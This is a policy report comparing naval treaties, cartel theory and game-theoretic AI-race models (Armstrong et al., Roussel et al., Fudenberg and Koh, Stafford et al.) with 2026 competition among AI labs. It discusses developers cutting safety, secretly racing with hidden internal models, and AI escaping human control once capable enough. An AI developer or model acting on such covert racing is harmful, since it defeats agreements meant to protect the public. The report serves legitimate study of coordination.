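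On October 12, 1934, Japanese officials approved *The Method and Main Points of Enlightening Public Opinion*, a plan for winning public support before the next round of talks. It asserted every country's "national right" to forces sufficient for its defense. Japan's negotiators in London then demanded the same upper limit for the Japanese, American and British navies. The United States and Britain objected that they had to defend several oceans, while Japan could keep its whole fleet in the western Pacific. Equal totals would have made Japan the strongest naval power there.

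The Washington Treaty could end no earlier than December 31, 1936, and only if a member gave two years' notice. Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934, and walked out of the next conference in January 1936. Britain, France and the United States signed a new treaty that March, but it limited the size and guns of individual ships, not total tonnage. Because Japan openly gave the required notice, the others had two years to prepare.

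### Whether a better ratio would have saved the treaties

On one reading, unequal terms last only while the weaker side thinks it cannot catch up. Kato Tomosaburo accepted 60 percent because he thought Japan could not, but by 1934 his successors were more hopeful. The United States had built well below its limits for a decade, so Japan's actual fleet was closer to parity than the treaty ratio implied. In March 1934 Congress authorized enough ships to reach the limits, so Japan would fall further behind if it stayed in the treaties. Japanese designers were also about to start work on battleships with 18-inch guns, which were larger than the treaty permitted. To match them, the United States would probably have needed ships too wide for the Panama Canal. Japan's naval leaders hoped that better ships would make up for smaller numbers.

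This explains why leaving looked attractive in 1934, but not why Japan demanded equality. Kato Kanji had claimed a right to equality in 1921, when Japan plainly could not outbuild the United States. In about 1923, a navy committee preparing for the next conference considered opening with a demand for parity. American industry was still far larger than Japan's in 1934. The demand had changed less than the balance of power inside the Japanese government, where the men who had accepted a smaller fleet were now dead, retired or afraid.

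That supports the other reading, in which Japanese politics and expansion in China would have ended the system whatever the ratio. The London Treaty is a partial test, since Japan received almost the 70 percent it had wanted, yet the opposition became more violent. The seizure of Manchuria also mattered, because it made conflict with the United States more likely and made it harder to justify a fleet designed around avoiding one. The full-scale war with China cannot have ended the limits, because it began only in July 1937, six months after they had expired.

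The second reading fits the timing better, but it understates the ratio's effect on Japanese politics. For more than a decade, Kato Kanji's followers used the 60 percent ratio as a simple grievance against every minister who favored restraint. A ratio of 70 percent in 1921 might have left them with less support, though it is hard to believe it would have stopped the army in Manchuria. In any case, Kato Tomosaburo was right about the alternative. In July 1940 Congress voted to enlarge the American navy by about 70 percent, a program Japan had no hope of matching.

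## Cartels: does restraint hold better between equal firms?

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to hold back output or keep prices up. Each member gains from the others' restraint but could earn more by secretly selling extra. Navies that agree to build fewer battleships face much the same problem. Cartels harm buyers, who pay more or go without, and are illegal in most countries. Oxera's *Package deal* explains that European Union law presumes cartels cause harm, so members have to prove otherwise if a customer sues. This report uses cartels only as evidence about cooperation. Economists have studied them closely, mostly to help governments prevent them, and can test the effect of equality between firms, though not between superpowers, in repeated experiments.

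### How much patience an agreement requires

Suppose the members of a cartel share a profit of 100 each year. A member that undercuts the others takes all 100 for one year. The others then cut their prices to cost, and nobody makes a profit again. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) uses this example to work out when cheating is profitable.

The answer depends on a firm's patience, the weight it puts on next year's profit compared with this year's. A firm with patience of 0.9 values 100 next year as much as 90 now. If its patience is d and its share of the profit is a, keeping the agreement is worth

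100a + 100ad + 100ad² + … = 100a / (1 − d)

and cheating is worth 100. The firm therefore keeps the agreement only if d is at least 1 − a. This minimum is its required patience, which economists call the critical discount factor.

Two equal firms each need patience of 0.5. If they split the profit 70/30, the larger firm needs only 0.3, but the smaller one needs 0.7, because it could gain 70 by cheating and has only 30 a year to lose. The agreement lasts only if both keep it, so the unequal split is more fragile. Five equal firms each need 0.8. An agreement is therefore easier to sustain between equal firms but harder with more of them, and in this example going from two equal firms to five raises the required patience more than the 70/30 split does.

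These thresholds assume that the other firms notice cheating and respond within a year. On that assumption they look easy to meet, since patience of 0.5 corresponds to an interest rate of 100 percent a year and 0.8 to 25 percent. *Capacity constraints, Mergers and Collusion* (Compte, Jenny and Rey, 2003) gives a formula for slower responses. If firms can observe or change prices only every four years, two equal firms need patience of 0.84, about as much as six that respond every year. Poor verification can therefore cancel the advantage of having few parties.

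Members can also save a failing agreement by dividing the profit differently. Suppose both firms in the 70/30 split have patience of 0.6. The smaller firm will cheat, but if the larger one gives it ten percentage points of the profit, both will keep the agreement. Ivaldi and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a group with one impatient member. Two firms with patience of 0.8 need only 20 percent of the profit each, which leaves 60 percent for a third firm that would otherwise cheat. With that share, the third firm will cooperate if its patience is at least 0.4. The drawback is that the other two have to give up profit to the firm they trust least.

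### When one firm is stronger

Equally capable firms have no obvious reason to accept unequal market shares. Ivaldi and colleagues point out that unequal shares usually mean one firm has lower costs, a better product or more capacity. In that case, the stronger firm may be more tempted to cheat than the weaker one.

For example, suppose customers will pay up to $10 for a product that one firm makes for $4 and the other for $5. In a price war, the lower-cost firm can charge just under $5, take every customer and make almost $1 a unit. It loses less from retaliation, so it needs patience of 0.6 to accept half the market. If it gets about 55 percent of the market instead, both firms need patience of about 0.55. Giving it more would increase the patience the higher-cost firm needs, so no split brings the requirement for both firms down to 0.5. If the higher-cost firm's costs were above $7, the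 lower-cost firm would earn more from a permanent price war than from half the market, and would not accept equal shares however patient it was.

Differences in capacity have a similar effect. Compte and colleagues find that if the smaller firms together cannot supply the whole market, the patience needed to sustain collusion equals the largest firm's share of total capacity, ignoring any capacity a firm has beyond the size of the market. Two firms with 70 and 30 percent of capacity therefore need patience of 0.7. The smaller firm cannot produce enough to punish the larger one severely.

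They apply this to Nestlé's 1992 bid for Perrier, then the largest seller of bottled water in France. By their estimates, Perrier could have supplied the whole market, while Nestlé and a third company, BSN, could each have supplied about a third of it. These three firms needed patience of 0.59 to collude. Nestlé planned to sell one of Perrier's main springs to BSN, which would have left two firms that could each supply the whole market and lowered the required patience to 0.50. Without that sale, the merger would have left one large firm and one small one, and raised the required patience to 0.75. So reducing the number of firms from three to two could have made collusion easier or harder, depending on how unequal the remaining two were.

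Inequality can also make an agreement easier to sustain. If three firms can each supply the whole market, they need patience of at least 0.67. If two of them can each supply only half the market, and the third has all the remaining capacity, the threshold falls to 0.50. The two smaller firms can still punish the leader by acting together, but each gains less from cheating because it cannot serve every customer. A leader can therefore be much stronger than any single rival without endangering the agreement, as long as the rivals can retaliate effectively as a group.

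Two firms can also be unequal in each of two markets but balanced overall. Ivaldi and colleagues note that if each firm leads in one market, dealing with both markets together can make collusion easier. The United States and the Soviet Union made a similar trade in 1972, when they limited missile defenses and offensive missiles together.

### When cheating could win for good

A cartel member that cheats usually faces the same competitors next year, when they can retaliate. That threat is weaker if one firm may soon drive the others out. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two equal firms, one of which might make a discovery that bankrupts the other. If the chance of this is 20 percent a year, the patience needed to sustain collusion, measured as the weight a firm puts on next year's profits relative to this year's, rises from 0.5 to about 0.63. At 50 percent, no amount of patience is enough, because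 neither firm can count on surviving to collect its future profits.

They consider collusion over research and development "very unlikely", since firms cannot easily observe each other's research and its results are slow and uncertain. They are also pessimistic about collusion in markets where customers favor the most popular product, because a brief price cut could give one firm a lasting lead. This danger resembles breakout and exists even between equal firms.

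The calculation takes the chance of a discovery as given, but an agreement to restrain research would reduce that chance. An agreement that worked would therefore become easier to keep. The parties would still have to know that research had slowed, and Ivaldi and colleagues doubt that firms can observe this.

### Equal and unequal players in the laboratory

Mason, Phillips and Nowell (1992), in *Duopoly Behavior in Asymmetric Markets*, tested the effect of equal costs by having pairs of people each choose how much to produce over at least 35 rounds. Both players had low costs in 19 pairs and high costs in 21, while the other 25 pairs had one low-cost and one high-cost player. The mixed pairs cooperated less than the equal pairs and took longer to settle into a pattern.

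In *An Experimental Analysis of the Complications in Colluding when Firms are Asymmetric*, Mason (2018) re-examined the data for the low-cost and mixed pairs. The players sat in separate rooms, did not know whom they were playing against, and earned real money. From round 35 on, each round had a one-in-five chance of being the last, so nobody could plan to cheat in a known final round.

Two low-cost players would each produce 32 units if they did not cooperate and 24 if they maximized their joint profit. They settled at about 29 each. In mixed pairs, the low-cost player would produce 36 units without cooperation and the high-cost player 24, and they settled at about 33 and 24.5. Equal pairs cut their combined output to about 9 percent below the non-cooperative level, compared with 4 percent for mixed pairs. High-cost players do not seem to have cut back, so any restraint in mixed pairs came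 from the stronger, low-cost player, though the estimate for high-cost players is too imprecise to show that they overproduced.

Cartel theory recommends the opposite, which is to give the stronger firm a larger share so that it has more to lose. Mason suggests that players may have disliked unequal earnings, or that the weaker ones may have been less patient. If people insist on this kind of fairness, the laggard may refuse the shares needed to keep the leader in an agreement.

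Mason and Phillips (1997), in *Information And Cost Asymmetry In Experimental Duopoly Markets*, found that pairs with equal costs cooperated more when the players knew each other's profits, but this knowledge did not change the total output of unequal pairs. This is some evidence that openness helps equal rivals cooperate, though knowing a competitor's profits is very different from knowing how close it is to a breakthrough.

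Fonseca and Normann (2008), in *Mergers, Asymmetries and Collusion*, varied the number of firms and how equal they were. Sixty people set prices for 300 simulated buyers, who would pay up to 100 each. There were six markets of each type, and all had the same total capacity. Each market ran for at least 30 rounds. The table compares average prices after the tenth round with the prices theory predicts if nobody cooperates.

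| | Capacity of each firm | Predicted price without cooperation | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal firms | 201, 201 | 66 | 78 |
| Two unequal firms | 268, 134 | 83 | 73 |
| Three equal firms | 134, 134, 134 | 32 | 65 |
| Three unequal firms | 160, 134, 108 | 48 | 44 |

Prices were about 12 points lower in the unequal markets than in equal ones with the same number of firms. Without cooperation, prices should have been higher in the unequal markets, because a very large firm can charge more on its own. Only the equal firms kept prices above the level predicted without cooperation. There were six markets of each type, so the individual comparisons are not very precise, and the difference between equal and unequal two-firm markets could plausibly be chance.

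The effect of the number of firms is harder to interpret. Prices were about 20 points higher with two firms than with three, but two firms would charge more even if they did not cooperate. Three equal firms priced 33 points above the predicted level, while two priced only 12 points above it. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that equality helps cooperation than that a third equal firm hurts it.

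### Cartels that negotiate

The players in these experiments had to coordinate through their choices alone. Economists call this tacit collusion, and it may be a poor guide to how rivals behave when they can negotiate. *Tacit versus Overt Collusion* (Davies and Olczak, 2008) compares experiments and European merger decisions with prosecuted cartels. In the experiments, tacit collusion occurred mostly between two equal firms, and the European Commission seems to have feared it mainly in similar markets. The prosecuted cartels had six members on average, often of very different sizes.

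This is probably the best evidence that a mutual restraint agreement does not need equal parties. Firms that talk can agree on unequal shares, exchange information and compensate a member that would otherwise leave. Governments negotiating over AI could do the same, although antitrust law may prevent AI companies from talking so freely. But large, unequal cartels may be easier to catch, and so overrepresented among those prosecuted. The prosecuted cases also show only that such cartels can form, not that inequality makes them last.

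Having one larger firm may help a cartel. *Endogenous Mergers and Collusion in Asymmetric Market Structures* assumes that some firm has to pay a fixed cost to organize the cartel. If every firm is small, none may earn enough from the cartel to cover that cost. If one is far larger than the rest, the small firms may have too little reason to stay. Collusion is therefore easiest in this model when the firms are moderately unequal. Something similar might be true of an arms agreement if one country had to pay for most of the monitoring, but inequality would matter less if the parties could share the cost.

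### The leader that held back

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) is a group of governments that set production quotas to keep oil prices up. Saudi Arabia, its largest producer, has at times accounted for most of the restraint. Mason compares Saudi production with that of two smaller members during a period when new supplies from the North Sea and elsewhere were pushing prices down. The figures are in millions of barrels a day.

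| | 1982 quota | 1982 output | 1983 quota | 1983 output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 7.65 | 6.96 | 5.00 | within quota |
| Iran | 1.20 | 2.40 | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Venezuela | 1.50 | 1.95 | 1.68 | 1.85 |

In 1982 Iran produced twice its quota and Venezuela exceeded its quota by about 30 percent. OPEC responded by doubling Iran's quota, raising Venezuela's and cutting Saudi Arabia's by more than a third. The two smaller countries complied more closely in 1983 mainly because their new quotas allowed most of what they were already producing.

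A large producer can have good reason to accept such a bargain. A $1 rise in the price of oil is worth $7 million a day to a country selling 7 million barrels a day, but only $1.5 million to one selling 1.5 million. If the cut needed to raise the price by that much costs $3 million a day in lost profit, only the larger country would gain by making it alone. A leader in AI would have less of this motive, because its rivals would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe about as much as it would.

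Mason gives two American examples of leaders making room for smaller rivals. U.S. Steel let its competitors gain market share for decades. In Texas during the Depression, the big oil companies could not get small producers to cut back, so they turned to the government. The Texas Railroad Commission, a state agency, then set quotas that favored the small producers. AI companies could similarly ask a government to bind the whole industry, but rival governments have no comparable authority above them.

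As other producers kept selling more, Saudi Arabia cut its own output further, to less than 3 million barrels a day by the summer of 1985. Later that year it stopped defending the price and began to win back its market share, and by mid-1986 the price of oil had fallen by more than half. Saudi Arabia could punish the others more severely than any of them could punish it, but for years it had not done so, and they had kept exceeding their quotas.

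## What models of an AI race say about close and unequal rivals

A race to build very powerful AI could end with one permanent winner, and a careless winner could cause a disaster that harms everyone, itself included. A price war costs a cartel's members only profit, and the cartel can survive it. Several groups of economists and political scientists have modeled an AI race. Some find that close rivals take the greatest risks, while others find that a desperate laggard does. Most study how careful rivals would be without an agreement, but their assumptions often imply what an agreement would be worth.

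### How the gap sets the leader's safety

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built one of the first models of an AI race. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works as intended, so a level of 0.8 means a 20 percent chance of disaster.

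A team gets 1 if it builds a safe AI, 1 minus its enmity if another team does, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't mind which team succeeds, while for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, and each knows the other's capability. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can win only by setting its own safety just below s minus the gap. Winning this way is worth about s − gap to the follower, because that is the chance that its AI works. Losing is worth s(1 − enmity). The follower will therefore try to overtake if

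s − gap > s(1 − enmity), or s > gap / enmity.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it sets its safety level to the gap divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 0.5, a gap of 0.1 gives a safety level of 0.2 and an 80 percent chance of disaster, while a gap of 0.4 gives a safety level of 0.8 and a 20 percent chance. At a gap of 0.5 or more, the leader takes every precaution.

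Knowing the gap can be dangerous. Under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, two teams face an average disaster risk of 42 percent when everyone's capability is public, assuming enmity is 0.5 and capabilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The risk is 56 percent if each team knows only its own capability. It falls to zero if neither team knows even that, because neither can tell whether cutting corners on safety would change the result. With five teams and public capabilities, the risk is 67 percent, because the top two of five are likely to be closer in capability than two teams alone would be.

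*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2024) models races in which the better performer is likely, but not certain, to win. In the model, states compete less when they learn they are far apart and cut safety drastically when they learn they are close. Races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

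### What an agreement would be worth

All this concerns the caution a leader chooses for itself. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that friendlier teams could agree to be safer, but do not calculate what either would gain. The following arithmetic is not theirs, though it uses their assumptions. Suppose both teams promise full safety. The leader still wins, and its AI is certain to work. With an enmity of 0.5, the payoffs are:

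| | Gap of 0.1 | Gap of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader, no agreement | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Leader, both keep the agreement | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Follower, no agreement | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Follower, both keep the agreement | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Follower, if it cheats | 0.9 | 0.6 |

The follower gains 0.4 from the agreement when the gap is small and 0.1 when it is large, and it would gain the same amount again by cheating. A close race therefore increases the agreement's value and the temptation to break it equally. The leader has no reason to cheat at either gap, because it already gets the best possible result.

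At other levels of enmity, the follower's gain from cheating no longer equals its gain from the agreement, but the ratio between them still doesn't depend on the gap. At an enmity of 0.8, for example, the follower gains four times as much by cheating as it gained from the agreement.

If the teams played this game repeatedly and returned to racing after any violation, the minimum patience the follower would need to keep an agreement would equal its enmity at either gap. Reducing the teams' hostility would therefore make an agreement easier to keep, but changing the gap between them would have no effect.

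But a race that someone wins for good is not repeated, so the leader may have no next round in which to punish cheating. A disaster could also end the game. To cheat, the follower must accept a 10 percent risk of disaster when the gap is small and a 40 percent risk when it is large. If disaster did end the game, cheating would put more of the follower's future at risk at the larger gap, so the follower would need less patience to keep to the agreement.

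### When a moratorium is stable

Roussel and colleagues start from the worry that states would always gain by breaking a moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in almost all economically relevant work. In their model, two states choose between racing and pausing. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its AI, a figure loosely based on surveys of experts, while a winner that paused has no such risk.

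A pause in this model is a temporary halt that makes development safe. One of the states still eventually wins, and it is more likely to be the one that was ahead. The model has four variables:

- the capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size;
- the winner's advantage, from 0 if losing the race safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything;
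- uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build superintelligence, which makes a given lead less decisive;
- the cost of losing control, measured against the benefit of winning safely. A cost of 2 means that disaster is twice as bad as a safe win is good.

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible situations. In "safe harmony" both states pause, and in "preemption" both race. In "trust" each state will pause if it expects the other to. In "subversion" the leader pauses and the laggard races. They say preemption dominates when the two states are near parity.

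The paper's formulas imply something more complicated. The table applies them to the paper's first example, where the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low. An outcome is stable if neither state would gain by changing its own choice.

| Leader's chance of winning if both pause | Lowest cost at which a joint pause is stable | Lowest cost at which nothing else is stable | Stable outcomes if the cost is 2 |
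|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 | both pause, or both race |
| 65% | 2.4 | 5.9 | both race |
| 80% | 3.1 | 3.1 | both race |
| 95% | 3.9 | 3.9 | leader pauses, laggard races |

Equal states can sustain a joint pause with less fear of disaster than unequal states, but they need more fear than unequal states before a pause is certain. When the cost of disaster is between 1.6 and 8.9, two equal states may both pause or both race, depending on what each expects the other to do.

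The first column of costs rises with the gap because a laggard creates less risk for each percentage point it adds to its chance of winning. If its rival pauses, a side with equal capability gains 32 percentage points by racing and creates a 12 percent risk of catastrophe. A laggard with a 5 percent chance of winning gains 14 points and creates a 3 percent risk, because it will probably lose anyway. The laggard therefore has to fear catastrophe more than an equal would before it gives up racing.

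The second column falls at first because a leader loses less by pausing alone. If the other side races, pausing cuts an equal rival's chance of winning from 50 to 18 percent, but cuts a leader's only from 95 to 81 percent. A leader that feels this secure can pause without relying on a promise, and a laggard that is frightened enough will then prefer to pause too. When the leader's chance of winning is about 80 percent, a cost of 3.1 is enough to make a joint pause the only stable outcome. This supports the view that a leader can bring about restraint, provided its lead is moderate. A larger lead makes the leader even more willing to pause alone but the laggard harder to persuade, and above about 80 percent a joint pause depends on the laggard.

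The other variables can matter as much as the gap between rivals. When rivals are equal, reducing the winner's advantage from 1 to 0.7 lowers the cost needed for a stable pause from 1.6 to about 0.8. Doubling the uncertainty has a similar effect.

Roussel and colleagues argue that fear of losing control has been rising, and cite open letters, opinion polls and the creation of government AI safety institutes. These are evidence of concern, but they don't show what any government would give up to avoid the danger, which the cost in the model measures. The paper is also a preprint that had not gone through peer review. In its model, each state chooses only once, so neither can stop for a month, see whether the other has stopped, and then decide again.

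### A prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

Critics of a moratorium usually describe the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a joint pause. According to Roussel and colleagues, Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in 2025 that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to pause if the other does and races only because it fears the other will not. Katzke and Futerman argued that restraint is a state's only rational strategy because a race makes war between great powers and loss of control more likely.

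Either description can be right within the same model. These are the payoffs to one of two equal states, calculated from the formulas of Roussel and colleagues for the same example:

| | Cost of 1 | Cost of 2 | Cost of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, the other pauses | 0.57 | 0.45 | −0.53 |
| Both race | 0.28 | 0.13 | −1.08 |
| It pauses, the other races | 0.06 | −0.06 | −1.04 |

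If the harm from a disaster is set at 1, the state should race regardless of what its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At 2, it should match its rival's choice, which makes it a trust dilemma. At 10, it should pause even if its rival races. Much of the dispute is therefore about how bad each government thinks a disaster would be compared with losing, and how likely it thinks racing is to cause one.

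Negotiators may need only good verification in a trust dilemma, because a state that can see its rival pausing wants to pause too. In a prisoner's dilemma, verification helps only if violations have consequences.

Unequal states may face different kinds of dilemma. At a cost of 2, a leader with an 80 percent chance of winning would rather pause if the laggard did, but the laggard would race either way. Each could be honest about its own incentives and still misjudge the other's. The leader would think the two sides needed to trust each other, while the laggard would see a proposed pause as a way to make its inferiority permanent, much as Moscow saw the American freeze proposal of 1964.

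In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), two firms face a growing risk of disaster, and neither can restart once it has stopped. If each sees the other's progress clearly, both eventually stop, though each would prefer to stop second. If monitoring is very poor, a firm that stops can't expect its rival to notice in time and follow, so both may race until disaster is certain. At intermediate levels of trust, meaning confidence that the rival is rational, the firms may stop at once or race to ruin. With high trust, rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

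### A leader that waits

In a later paper, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh let firms slow down, stop and restart as often as they like. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, more slowly than AI does when a firm develops it at full speed. If the more capable firm's AI gets ahead of safety research, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits. Neither firm ever wins the race outright. Until a disaster strikes, each firm earns more as its own AI improves and less as its rival's does.

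One possible pattern is that both firms always race. The other is "pacing", in which firms that are level advance only as fast as safety research allows. If one firm is ahead, the follower races to catch up while the leader slows down or stops to wait, as long as safety research is not too far behind.

Which pattern can last depends on the rate of disaster, averaged in a particular way over the course of a race. Suppose a firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at a rate of 2, its rival's lowers them at a rate of 1, and safety research moves at half of full speed. If both firms race, each firm's profits grow faster by 0.5 than if both pace. Pacing isn't worth it if the average disaster rate is below 0.5.

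A firm loses more by slowing down if its rival will race regardless, because it gives up its own progress and still suffers from its rival's. It loses 1 in growth, so constant racing remains an equilibrium until the disaster rate exceeds 1. At disaster rates between 0.5 and 1, the firms may race or pace depending on what each expects. Above 1, pacing can last, but constant racing is no longer an equilibrium because even a leader whose rival always races gains from slowing down for a while.

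One of the paper's examples falls in the middle range. A leader whose AI is just within the limits of safety research considers slowing down to let a less capable follower catch up. If the follower then paces too, both are permanently safe. If the follower keeps racing, the leader earns 0.340 by waiting, but would have earned 0.345 by racing from the start. The leader's choice therefore depends on what it expects the follower to do after catching up.

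In this model the follower gives up nothing until it has caught up, and the leader has to sacrifice its advantage. In the work by Roussel and colleagues, by contrast, a joint pause preserves the leader's advantage, and the laggard may refuse it. Something similar to this model happened with missiles after 1967, when the United States stopped adding launchers and the Soviet Union kept building until it was willing to accept a freeze. But the leader will keep racing despite the risk of catastrophe if safety research is so far behind that waiting would reduce growth too much and still leave it exposed to disaster.

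Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is easier to sustain when disaster is more likely, when firms are more patient, and when safety research advances faster. Faster safety research also makes racing less dangerous, but in their model this matters less than the faster growth it allows pacing firms. When the danger is low and firms care little enough about the future, two evenly matched firms always race, even if they can threaten to punish each other.

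The paper also considers firms that use new models internally before releasing them. A firm that has promised to pace can then race in secret until its rival sees the results. If models stay hidden for six months and safety research moves at half of full speed, the cheater gains a permanent lead of three months' progress at full speed. In the middle range of danger, pacing therefore works only if the delay before release is short enough. Above that range, pacing can work at any delay, because getting ahead of safety research is too dangerous to be profitable. Evaluators inside the companies could shorten the delay by revealing progress before release.

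### Laggards who gamble

Fudenberg and Koh assume that only the most advanced AI can cause a disaster, so a leader that waits need not fear one from a less capable follower racing to catch up. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, instead assumes that a follower can cause a disaster by deploying a technology it doesn't yet understand.

In one model, two states gain knowledge by chance over time, in three steps, and at each point they can deploy the technology or wait. Deploying the most powerful version a state can build carries a large risk. A weaker version is safer because the state understands it better. At the third step, the technology is entirely safe and certain to work. In one example, a state at the first or second step runs an 11 percent risk of disaster with its most powerful version and a 1 percent risk with a version one step below.

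Suppose the leader is at the second step and the laggard at the first. The laggard can wait and perhaps lose the race, or deploy immediately at an 11 percent risk of disaster. If it catches up, it can deploy something just as powerful at a 1 percent risk. A hostile laggard with a reasonable chance of success may therefore be more dangerous while it is behind than after it has caught up. The leader may also deploy sooner to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster.

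If the state that is behind is moderately hostile, or its technology is unlikely to work, it waits to deploy until it has caught up. A tie is then more dangerous than a gap, because both states deploy once they are level. If hostility is low enough, neither state deploys until its technology is safe, and the gap makes no difference.

Stafford and colleagues found similar patterns with more than two states, and when even the most advanced technology carried some risk. They warn against trying to manipulate the gap between great powers and think reducing hostility is likely to work better. In their model, a smaller gap can raise or lower the risk, but greater enmity never lowers it.

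### A bargain that needs a gap

Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, examine another possible agreement, in which the laggard stops its own research and the leader shares its older discoveries in return. They compare it to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised help with civilian nuclear technology to countries that renounced nuclear weapons.

In this model, each discovery brings immediate benefits and might also be the breakthrough that wins the race. If the immediate benefits are small, a laggard far enough behind drops out without any bargain. If they are larger and the final prize is very valuable, a bargain may require a gap that is neither too small nor too large. In one example, the rivals strike a bargain only when the gap is two discoveries. A laggard one discovery behind prefers to race because it has a good chance of winning, and a leader three or more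 ahead faces too little threat to make buying off the laggard worthwhile.

Lowering the stakes doesn't always make agreement easier. When Stafford and Trager made losing a quarter as bad in their model, the laggard would accept the bargain whatever the gap, but the leader would never offer it. Paying the laggard to stop research can also fail where sharing technology works, because the laggard falls further behind until it is no longer a threat, and the leader can then stop paying. Sharing technology keeps the gap constant, so the laggard can still threaten to resume racing.

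Some of these bargains can work even if the leader can't tell whether the laggard is doing secret research, provided the breakthrough is likely to be far away or accidents would do enough harm. But only the laggard holds back its research, while the leader keeps working toward the breakthrough and may cause accidents on the way. This is a weaker form of restraint than a joint pause, and the laggard must accept that it will lose.

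### Why the models disagree

The effect of parity depends largely on how the agreement would change the gap. If it preserves the leader's advantage, the laggard usually needs persuading, and a small gap reduces its sacrifice. If it lets the laggard catch up, the leader needs persuading instead. A real pause on AI could fall between these cases, because the laggard might keep learning from methods the leader had already developed. The parties could also share the sacrifice, for example by setting a ceiling slightly above the leader's present level. The models mostly fix the terms in advance, which leaves little room for such negotiation.

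The models also differ in who can cause a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues and Roussel and colleagues assume that only the winner can, so a laggard that is almost certain to lose adds little danger. Stafford and colleagues assume that a losing state can also cause a disaster for everyone. Their assumption seems more realistic for cyberweapons or automated military systems, which a state might deploy well before anyone had won. The assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster better fits the fear that AI will escape human control once it passes some high level of capability.

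The models also differ in whether rivals have time to respond, which explains why Armstrong and colleagues find knowledge of a rival's progress dangerous, while Fudenberg and Koh find it helpful. In a race with a single decision, a team can use the information only to work out how much safety it must give up to win. If the race continues, it can also use the information to check that its rival has slowed down, and speed up again if it hasn't. Automated AI research could make a lead of a few weeks decisive, which would make a real race more like one with a single decision. Slower progress, or methods that spread quickly between developers, would make it more like a continuing race.

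## Close rivals among AI companies, 2025 and 2026

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic, which were nearly equal in AI capability, both began calling for limits on how fast AI advances. By early December each had slowed some of its own work and OpenAI had matched one of Anthropic's promises, but no binding limit covered both companies.

### How large the gap is

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines the results of many tests into one capabilities index. In September 2026 it scored OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 167 and the model Anthropic released that week at 165. The best score has been rising by 14 to 15 points a year, so a two-point lead equals about seven weeks of progress. Epoch also found that the median lead on its index lasted about seven weeks.

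A company may be further ahead than its released models suggest. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He thought Anthropic had probably lost much of a several-month lead by waiting.

The order may also have changed since September. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Google says the last of them ranks first on an index of coding agents, though the index covers only coding. At the end of November Amodei said American companies were rarely more than a few months apart, a looser estimate than Epoch's but compatible with it.

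A week's lead may also be worth more than it used to be. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If its rivals have sped up as much, seven weeks now bring about as much progress as 14 did in 2025.

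### A pause that required a lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions the company will take as its models become more dangerous. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped that commitment in the version that took effect on February 24, 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

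The new policy follows the argument that a company needs a lead to be careful without falling behind its rivals. If leads were as short as Epoch's figures suggest, Anthropic would seldom have been far enough ahead for a long pause.

The Mythos delay fits this argument too. Anthropic held the model back for about four months when Amodei believed it was several months ahead, while the delay it announced in November was only six weeks. The comparison is rough, because the first delayed the release of a finished model and the second delayed the training of a new one. Amodei also described the lead only afterwards, while defending the company's record.

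By June Anthropic was discussing joint restraint. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic's conclusion that a meaningful slowdown would require several well-funded companies near the frontier, in several countries, to agree. Tech Trenches dismissed Anthropic's pledge to slow down if every rival did the same, arguing that one of them never would. Close competition had made Anthropic less willing to promise to pause alone, but it also gave the company a reason to want a pause that bound everybody.

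### The summer of 2026

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July included leaders of rival AI companies, among them Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and the chief strategy officer of Google DeepMind. Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that nobody was willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped the letter would create common knowledge that coordination might be needed. He wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

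That could matter if the companies are in a trust dilemma. But the signers did not commit their employers to anything, and many did not want AI development to stop. *The Pacing of the Frontier*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a reader who distinguishes pausing, which means stepping on the brakes, from pacing, which means not attaching a rocket engine to the car.

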